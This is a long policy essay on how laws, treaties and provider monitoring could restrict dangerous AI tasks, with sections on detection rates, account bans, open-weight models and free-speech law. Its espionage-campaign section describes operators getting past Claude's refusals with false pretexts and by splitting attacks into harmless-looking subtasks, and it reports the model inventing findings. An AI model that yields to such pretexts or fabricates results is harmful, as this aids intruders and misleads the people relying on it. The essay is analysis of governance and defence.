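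In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hoped some Republicans would support it. Reason connects his proposal to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

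A narrower law could forbid the task instead of the ability. For example, it could prohibit anyone from instructing an AI to run a project meant to improve a frontier model's general abilities, but let people use the same AI to repair payroll software. Such a law would not affect the hospital in the earlier example.

However, AI research consists largely of smaller jobs, such as fixing code and reading test results. An engineer could give these to an AI one at a time and make the important decisions herself. If the law allowed this, she might still get most of the speed-up from using AI, but if it didn't, AI companies could hardly use AI to write software. Legislators would also need to decide how to treat safety research. An AI that looks for signs of deception in another model is doing AI research, and its findings may help the developer build a more capable model as well as a safer one.

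### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A halt by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. Their November 2025 draft treaty would have the two countries lead a global coalition.

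The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but could do smaller ones freely. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, so the treaty would forbid some models that European law does not place in its riskiest class. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

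Developers could still improve their models by finding better training methods, so the draft also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second category would presumably include research on ways to train a large model on many small, scattered groups of chips. These prohibitions could apply to a mathematician working on paper, or to someone who asks an existing AI for a better training algorithm.

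Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could kill everyone, and they argue that governments should not accept even a 10 percent chance of extinction. They concede that the treaty they propose would give up some useful AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely could reasonably find these drawbacks too great.

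They also warned that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. A year later, this has become a serious problem, because the treaty was meant to stop progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, and METR's estimate suggests AI is already making that research considerably faster.

### The red lines campaign

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has broader support, partly because it leaves the details to governments. It asks them to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it at launch. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and individual employees of OpenAI, Google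 DeepMind and Anthropic.

The campaign suggests examples instead of a fixed list. Some are uses of AI, such as nuclear launch decisions, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and passing off a machine as a human. Others concern what AI systems can do. Governments might ban systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, or systems that nobody can switch off. They might also ban the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

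Another example is AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. An AI company that told its model to build a better successor would have authorised this, so the company might not cross the line. The American bill would make it illegal even to possess a model that could build one. People can sign the call without choosing between these two positions, so the long list of signatures is better evidence that they support having red lines than that they agree on where to draw them. A treaty would also need to specify how capable a system must be before it is forbidden.

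### What a universal ban gains and loses

If a task is illegal for everyone, officials do not have to vet applicants or judge why somebody wanted it done, and a thief gains nothing by claiming to be a security tester. A developer also cannot exempt its own staff because it trusts them. This matters because developers can use their most capable models months before anyone else, often without the safeguards that customers face.

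The ban would also stop people who want to repair the damage. An August 2026 industry letter said that AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" and predicted that attackers would use AI more often and in more complicated ways (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI had never let their models look for weaknesses in cryptography, they would have had nothing to report to the government, and banks might have waited years to replace the weak systems.

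A universal ban also rewards anyone who breaks it, and the reward grows as more people obey. If nine laboratories stop studying a cipher, a tenth that continues in secret may find a weakness that nobody else knows about. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for years, even though germs are an unreliable weapon and may infect the attacker's own side. A secret way to read other countries' messages is useful immediately and carries no such risk.

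Even strict bans often allow a little defensive work. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member state up to a tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment. The NSA's reported request included a similar exception for a small team. For attacks on existing ciphers, such an exception seems better than a complete ban or unrestricted research, as long as the exception ends once the important systems have moved to the new standards.

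The NSA should not be the team's only supervisor, though. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret rather than have it repaired. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the post-quantum standards and does not gather intelligence, could also see the results and press for repairs.

A complete ban is easier to defend when nobody needs the result. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, living cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because human immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody could make such a cell at the time, so a ban would have taken nothing away from doctors or companies, and scientists can study many of the possible defences without building one. Nobody depends on superintelligence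 yet either, but many of the steps towards it are useful and profitable in themselves, and people who want to ban it still disagree about which steps the ban should cover.

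## How would a breach be detected and stopped?

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on 8 December 2026 Anthropic announced it would no longer let any customer use Claude to help break encryption. A rule like this, whether a company or a legislature makes it, has little effect unless somebody can recognise the requests that break it. A model can refuse such requests, its provider can monitor customers, somebody can report a suspect to an authority, and prosecutors can bring charges after harm has occurred.

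| Means | What the decision rests on | When it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | One conversation | Before the answer | The user's real purpose, and his other conversations |
| Monitoring by the provider | A customer's activity on one service | During the work or soon after | Anything he does on another service |
| Report to an authority | What the provider sends, plus official records | After somebody has become suspicious | Whatever providers overlook or keep to themselves |
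| Prosecution | Seized devices, messages, payments and witnesses | Usually after the harm | People whom police cannot identify or arrest |

Of these, only refusal can prevent the AI from giving the answer at all. It also intrudes least on privacy, because no person has to read the conversation. But it relies on the least information, and models already refuse many honest requests. A court has far more information, but it usually gets the case after the damage is done.

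### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000, or 1,000 a day, is for a forbidden task. Its detector catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted requests. These numbers are invented and, if anything, overstate the detector's accuracy.

The detector raises 990 true alarms a day and about 100,000 false ones, because it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the nearly 100 million permitted requests. It flags 99 percent of forbidden requests, but a police officer would want to know the chance that a flagged request is forbidden, which is only about 1 percent.

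The result depends heavily on how rare the task is and on whether anything checks the alarms.

| Forbidden requests | Checks | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | One | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two, equally good and independent | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | Two, equally good and independent | 10 | 100 | 9% |
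| 1 in 100,000 | Two, but the second clears only 90% of false alarms | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, but that is hard to achieve. Two filters trained on similar examples will probably both mistake a malware analyst for an attacker, so the last row is more realistic than the third. People make different mistakes from filters, but spending five minutes on each of the 101,000 alarms would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

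The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. If the model refuses, one honest request in 1,000 fails, which is annoying but bearable. Closing 100,000 innocent users' accounts a day would ruin the business, and no police force could investigate 100,000 names a day. A provider can therefore refuse a request based on one alarm, but it needs much better evidence before it reports anyone.

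It can get some of that evidence by looking at accounts instead of single requests. If errors are random, an honest customer who sends 100 requests a day has about a 10 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm that day, but only about a 0.015 percent chance of setting off at least three. Somebody who sends 100 forbidden requests would set off about 99 alarms. The errors are not random for honest security testers, because their daily work resembles an attack, which is one practical reason to vet them in advance.

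### A campaign against thirty organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case of detection. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. The group had about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

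Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operators spent two to ten minutes.

The operators got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so Claude could rarely see the whole plan.

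Anthropic says its monitoring eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human tester could do by hand. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Monitoring caught this campaign, but only after some of the intrusions had worked. The only detailed account is Anthropic's, and readers cannot tell from it how many campaigns the company missed. Claude's errors also hindered the operators. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check everything. With a more reliable model, the group would have achieved more before anyone noticed.

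The targets may notice an attack that the AI provider misses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Prosecution is much less useful against state-sponsored hackers, because the government that sponsors them is unlikely to hand them over.

### Millions of bans

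Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's ban totals combine would-be criminals with people who broke the terms of service or connected from countries it doesn't serve, so the sixteenfold rise in bans doesn't show that misuse grew as much. For a study of attack methods, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a tiny fraction of all the bans in that period.

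Anthropic reversed about 3 percent of the bans that users appealed in early 2025 and about 11 percent a year later. The increase suggests that either the bans became less accurate or the reviewers became more lenient. If the bans that users did not appeal were wrong as often as the ones they did, the company would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number is surely lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

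A provider also loses money when it enforces its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, customers whose use violated its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic disclosed this as a risk to its growth. A law that relied on companies to monitor their customers would need outside audits of the monitoring.

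Detection works best for child abuse images. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports. For 12,614 of these, software matched an uploaded file to the digital fingerprint of a known image, a method that makes few mistakes even when the material is very rare. No similar set of fingerprints exists for forbidden requests, because anyone can ask for the same thing in new words.

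By comparison, prosecutors and police have made little use of AI companies' records. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 legal demands for the content of users' conversations or files and disclosed data in response to 62, covering 84 accounts. It received another 224 demands for details such as names and payments. Officials also made ten emergency requests, and the company disclosed data in response to one.

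### An account that nobody reported

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence, and the company sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. About eight months later, the account's 18-year-old owner allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

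OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not reported the account. Its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that it then required for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user might never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria it would have reported the account. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

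The case is a strong argument for reporting sooner, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. The reviewers saw one disturbing account among many, and outsiders don't know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A report also might not have led the police to act in time. Still, a company that closes an account over possible violence has already judged the matter serious. The user could open another account after the ban, whereas a report would have let the police compare the conversations with their own records.

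In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require them to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026).

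One such detail is what the recipient of a report can do with it. An authority that hears from several companies could connect pieces that look harmless separately. This would help because, as OpenAI observed in February 2026, malicious users seldom stick to one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of a job. But Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found that incident rules had no way to add up related events that each fell below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses. Almost all the bodies that evaluate AI also had no power to act on their findings.

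### Models that nobody watches

All of this depends on a provider that can see the requests and wants to obey the law. People can run open-weight models without such a provider, and the best of these models are getting much better at hacking.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models achieved on an average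 of 20 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, whose release in June had alarmed Washington. On one simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These differences are too small to mean much, but the two models were clearly similar in ability. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

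Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot released it, so an ordinary customer would have got far more help from Kimi than from Mythos 5. Kimi's attacks succeeded even though Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But the simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

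In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The December results fit that estimate. So does an American assessment, CAISI (2026), which found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was similar in hacking ability to a closed model released four months earlier. Restricting a closed model's hacking therefore delays access to that ability by roughly half a year, until people can download an equivalent model.

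Once users have downloaded a model's weights, they can remove its refusals, and nobody monitors the conversations or has anything to report. The developer cannot recall the weights. The remaining safeguards are prosecution and the victim's own defences.

Companies that rent out computing hardware may be another point of control for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, so many would have to rent it, and the rental company knows who is paying even if it can't read the prompts. Smaller models will presumably acquire the same abilities in time, and criminals will then no longer need to rent so much hardware.

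A foreign provider may keep detailed logs, but a court in Ohio cannot easily get them from, say, Beijing, and the provider may see no reason to refuse requests that American law forbids. Private deployments can be just as hard to inspect when the developer is American. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and under some business contracts the provider doesn't keep the customer's prompts. In those cases the customer may have its own logs, which help detect misuse by an employee but not by the employer itself.

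### Names, logs and privacy

Identity checks would make it harder for a banned user to keep using a service through a second account. AI companies already check users who get special access, and a law could require them to check everyone. It could also require companies that rent out chips to check their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

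The objection to identity checks is that some people would stop asking chatbots about debts, pregnancies and violent husbands if they had to show a passport first. A store of identity documents would attract thieves, and people without documents would lose access. Criminals can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so an identity check would have led investigators to the victim.

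A narrower law would address most of these concerns by requiring identification only for restricted work, such as writing exploits, and leaving ordinary questions anonymous. An independent company could also confirm that a user is a real person with no current ban, without telling the AI provider the user's name. Neither would do much about stolen accounts, which need better sign-in security.

Retained logs raise a harder problem because they help investigators but threaten users' privacy. Without records, Anthropic could hardly have reconstructed the espionage campaign, and a prosecutor could not show that a series of innocent-looking requests belonged to one plan. But a complete log of someone's conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than their diary. Hackers and divorce lawyers would want it, and so would any government trying to find out who had been asking about protests. A company's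 promises about how it will use a log do not bind someone who steals it.

Under American law, an agency can already take the more limited step of asking a company to preserve a particular user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order. Anthropic notes that such a request does not itself oblige the company to hand anything over. This works only if the data still exists when the request arrives, so a legislature could require providers to keep conversations for a few weeks and then delete all but the flagged ones. Investigators would lose some slow-moving cases, but that seems acceptable to avoid storing everybody's conversations indefinitely.

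Mandatory reporting also has a precedent. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of it, but the law does not require them to search for it. The reason is partly constitutional. If the government orders a company to search its customers' files, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply. A law that required AI companies to scan every prompt for signs of crime would face the same challenge.

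OpenAI (2025) says it may disclose a user's data if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. A legislature could require such disclosure. Critics would object that a man with violent thoughts may be confiding in a chatbot because he doesn't dare tell a person, and that fear of the police would stop him from doing even that. Doctors and therapists have long worked with a similar exception to confidentiality, which suggests that a narrow duty need not destroy trust. However, a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript to go on, without a therapist's knowledge of the patient.

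If a company risks a fine for every missed report and nothing for a needless one, it will report almost everything, much as American banks send the authorities millions of reports of suspicious transactions a year. A better law would require a report only after a trained person has reviewed the conversation and found a serious danger to life, and would protect companies that make an honest mistake, whether by reporting or by failing to report. The person reported also needs some protection, because a user whom Anthropic bans can appeal, but someone whose conversations went to the police by mistake might never find out.

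## Does freedom of speech protect a request to an AI?

An American charged with making a forbidden request could argue that the request was speech. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts have struck down many criminal laws under it. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so a user has no constitutional complaint when ChatGPT refuses to answer a question. The user may have one if government officials forced the company to refuse, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a business into suppressing views they dislike.

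### Asking, receiving and answering

If a state banned people from asking chatbots how to pick a lock, a user could claim that freedom of speech protects the question. A prompt consists of words, and someone who asks for a satirical poem about the governor is clearly using the AI to express herself. But a prompt can also work as a command, and American courts have said little about requests to machines.

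She could also claim a right to receive the answer, even if the AI has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, not those of the foreign senders. EFF, a digital rights group, makes the same argument for chatbot users.

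The developer could claim that the answer is its own speech, though this claim is the most doubtful. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues that a language model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. But a developer makes many choices about what its model will say and in what tone. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) that some of those choices are expressive, but that no extreme answer is right.

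### What courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American case to test these claims. A Florida mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, which she blamed on his conversations with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The mother's lawyers responded by citing an old case about Blackie, a talking cat. The court in that case saw no need for Blackie's owners to assert his rights because he could "clearly speak for himself", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

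In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the main claims proceed. She held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that those words were speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that no appeals court reviewed the decision, because the parties settled in January 2026. The article contrasts the decision with *Walters*, a defamation case about ChatGPT, in which the court applied ordinary libel law as though the output were a publisher's speech.

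Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children who do not exist. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a child. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Its ruling, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which lets people possess obscene material at home, and on a 2002 decision that refused to treat images of virtual children like images of real ones. The judges had concerns about applying those precedents to AI images but felt bound by them, according to ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg*. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. An Ohio defendant, Cody Prater,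 lost a similar challenge before a jury convicted him (Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*).

The *Anderegg* ruling does not protect the request. The trial judge left the production charge in place, so Anderegg may still go to prison for getting an AI to make images that he could lawfully keep at home.

A dispute in Minnesota may produce a ruling on developers' rights. A state law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids website operators and software developers to let users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, calling the law an overbroad restriction on speech. The trial judge refused to block it because xAI had waited nearly three months and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge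 Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, an appeals court suspended the law while it considers the case. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

Developers have had less success with the related argument that personalised feeds are speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports a ruling that personalised social media feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' interests, not speech. A chatbot's developer could distinguish its product fairly easily, because a chatbot writes new sentences, while a feed mostly orders other people's posts. Anthropic's victory over the Pentagon in California doesn't help developers here, because it concerned the company's own public criticism, not Claude's answers.

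### Why topics are harder to ban than acts

The government can restrict speech if it has a good enough reason, and how good the reason must be depends mainly on what the law targets. A law that singles out a subject or an opinion faces strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. To pass, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little more speech than the interest requires.

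A law that applies regardless of what people say, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park, faces intermediate scrutiny. The law needs only to serve an important government interest and fit that interest reasonably closely. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive method, but it must leave people other ways to communicate.

Laws against acts such as fraud usually face neither test, even if the criminal used words. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect offers to supply child sexual abuse material or requests to obtain it. The statute in that case did not cover people who knowingly asked for virtual images, as users of an image generator do.

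A ban on a topic affects everyone who wants to discuss it, including people with no crime in mind, whereas a ban on an act leaves people free to talk about the act. A legislature can also use bans on topics to silence its critics.

### A break-in and a recipe

One hypothetical statute makes it a crime to direct an AI agent to break into a computer without authorisation, and another makes it a crime to ask an AI how to make an epidemic pathogen.

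The break-in law is easy to defend because the instruction sets the crime in motion, much as pressing a key does. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered software that gave currency traders signals to buy and sell. The seller had advertised it to people who would follow the signals automatically. The court refused to treat the signals as protected speech because they were meant to cause action without anyone thinking about them. That reasoning fits an order to an AI agent fairly well. Even if a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the law would serve an important interest in preventing break-ins, and the defendant could still write about hacking or ask how break-ins work.

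The pathogen law would probably face strict scrutiny, since police would have to read a question and identify its subject to know whether somebody had broken the law. No judge would doubt that preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest. The state would have more difficulty showing that the law is narrowly tailored, because it would cover a vaccine researcher and a journalist testing a chatbot's safeguards, but not a terrorist who put the same question to a search engine or a librarian. The state could answer that an AI corrects its user's mistakes, which a library book can't do. That would be a good reason to treat AI differently if the state could prove it with experiments.

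Government lawyers would rely heavily on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving such organisations training or expert advice, because even peaceful help could free their resources for violence. The government did not have to show that this particular advice would lead to an attack. But the ban covered only help coordinated with listed organisations, and Americans could still say what they liked about them. The pathogen law, by contrast, would apply to a curious student with no connection to any terrorist.

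A contract killer followed instructions in a book called *Hit Man* to murder three people, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the lawsuit. But for the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer is unlikely to concede this. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

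Both precedents suggest that the pathogen law needs a mental-state requirement. Congress included one in a 1999 law that made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the teaching to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the pupil intends to use it that way. A matching offence for the person who asks would probably survive a challenge. But it would not cover anyone whose intention prosecutors could not prove, and that gap may be unacceptable when the danger is an epidemic.

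### Permission before speaking

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have stopped them only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

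Licensing can also be a prior restraint, as Daniel Bernstein argued when officials told him he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeals judges agreed that source code was speech and struck down the licensing rules, largely because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no proper access to a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do.

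Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to proposals to require a licence before a developer releases a model and to classify dangerous AI research as secret. They think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect courts to protect a model's output as the amplified speech of the person using it, without giving the model any rights of its own.

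Mark and Scher consider licensing much the safer proposal. A licensing scheme that restricts speech can be lawful if its standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants have access to a court, and the government has to justify each refusal. Tests for biological knowledge would probably still face strict scrutiny because they single out a subject, but Mark and Scher think *Holder* would help the government there. A compulsory licence for users who want to ask about pathogens would presumably need the same safeguards. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic lacked most of these safeguards, whereas a sanctions order would at least have had to respect the exemption for "informational materials".

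Classifying research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to meet something like Stewart's test. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that it could, since nobody had yet demonstrated the kind of destruction that AI might cause. The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 are stronger evidence of danger, but the companies said there was no immediate threat, which would make it harder for the government to prove one.

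The best reason to trust the paper's overall advice is its caution. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection when drafting laws.

### Crimes too vague to obey

Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too unclear for people to tell what it forbids. This rule comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, so it applies even if a request to an AI is not speech. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had tried for years to apply those words, with inconsistent results.

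The word "recipe" could cause similar trouble in the pathogen law. A full set of instructions is a recipe, but a question about drying bacteria might be about one step in a recipe or about making yoghurt. The bill to ban superintelligence has a worse problem. Nobody has built a superintelligence, yet the bill would punish people for possessing systems with traits that "could lead to" one.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of vagueness by requiring knowledge or intent, because a person who means to cause an epidemic needs little warning that the law forbids what he is doing. The plaintiffs in *Holder* argued that "training" and "expert advice" were vague, but they lost, partly because the law applied only to people who knew whom they were helping.

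### A right to compute

Some states want to protect computing beyond what the First Amendment requires. Montana passed the first such law, the Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. Under the act, government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest if they infringe the rights to property and free expression. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies to hardware too. A Montana law that limited how many AI chips a person could own might raise no free speech issue in a federal court, but it would still have to pass the state's test.

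The Act's examples of compelling interests include dealing with deceptive uses of AI and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. The Act probably would not stop Montana from adopting the break-in law. The state could also make the circular argument that a task it has just banned no longer falls under "lawful purposes". A court would probably reject that argument, since otherwise the Act would protect nothing.

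The Act cannot block a federal law or a treaty, and a later Montana legislature can amend it. A right in the state's constitution would be harder to remove. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed a constitutional amendment of this kind in 2025, and legislators in Ohio proposed an ordinary statute.

### Europe's proportionate limits

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects the freedom to receive and impart information, so a European user would not need a precedent like *Lamont*. But the article also lists reasons for restricting that freedom, including public safety and the prevention of crime. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue one of the listed aims and be "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means it must meet a pressing need and be proportionate.

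A European court reviewing the pathogen law would ask how dangerous the pathogen was, how severe the penalty was and whether researchers had an exemption. It would not presume the law invalid because it singles out a topic, so a carefully drafted version would have a better chance at the European Court of Human Rights than at the US Supreme Court. Developers would also have a weaker position in Europe. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Estonia to hold a news website liable for its readers' hateful comments.

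Britain's offence of requesting a fake intimate image would face the same test, and its defence of reasonable excuse should help it pass. If a British court found the offence disproportionate and could not interpret the Act to avoid the problem, it could declare that the Act conflicts with the Convention but could not strike the offence down. Parliament would decide whether to change the Act.
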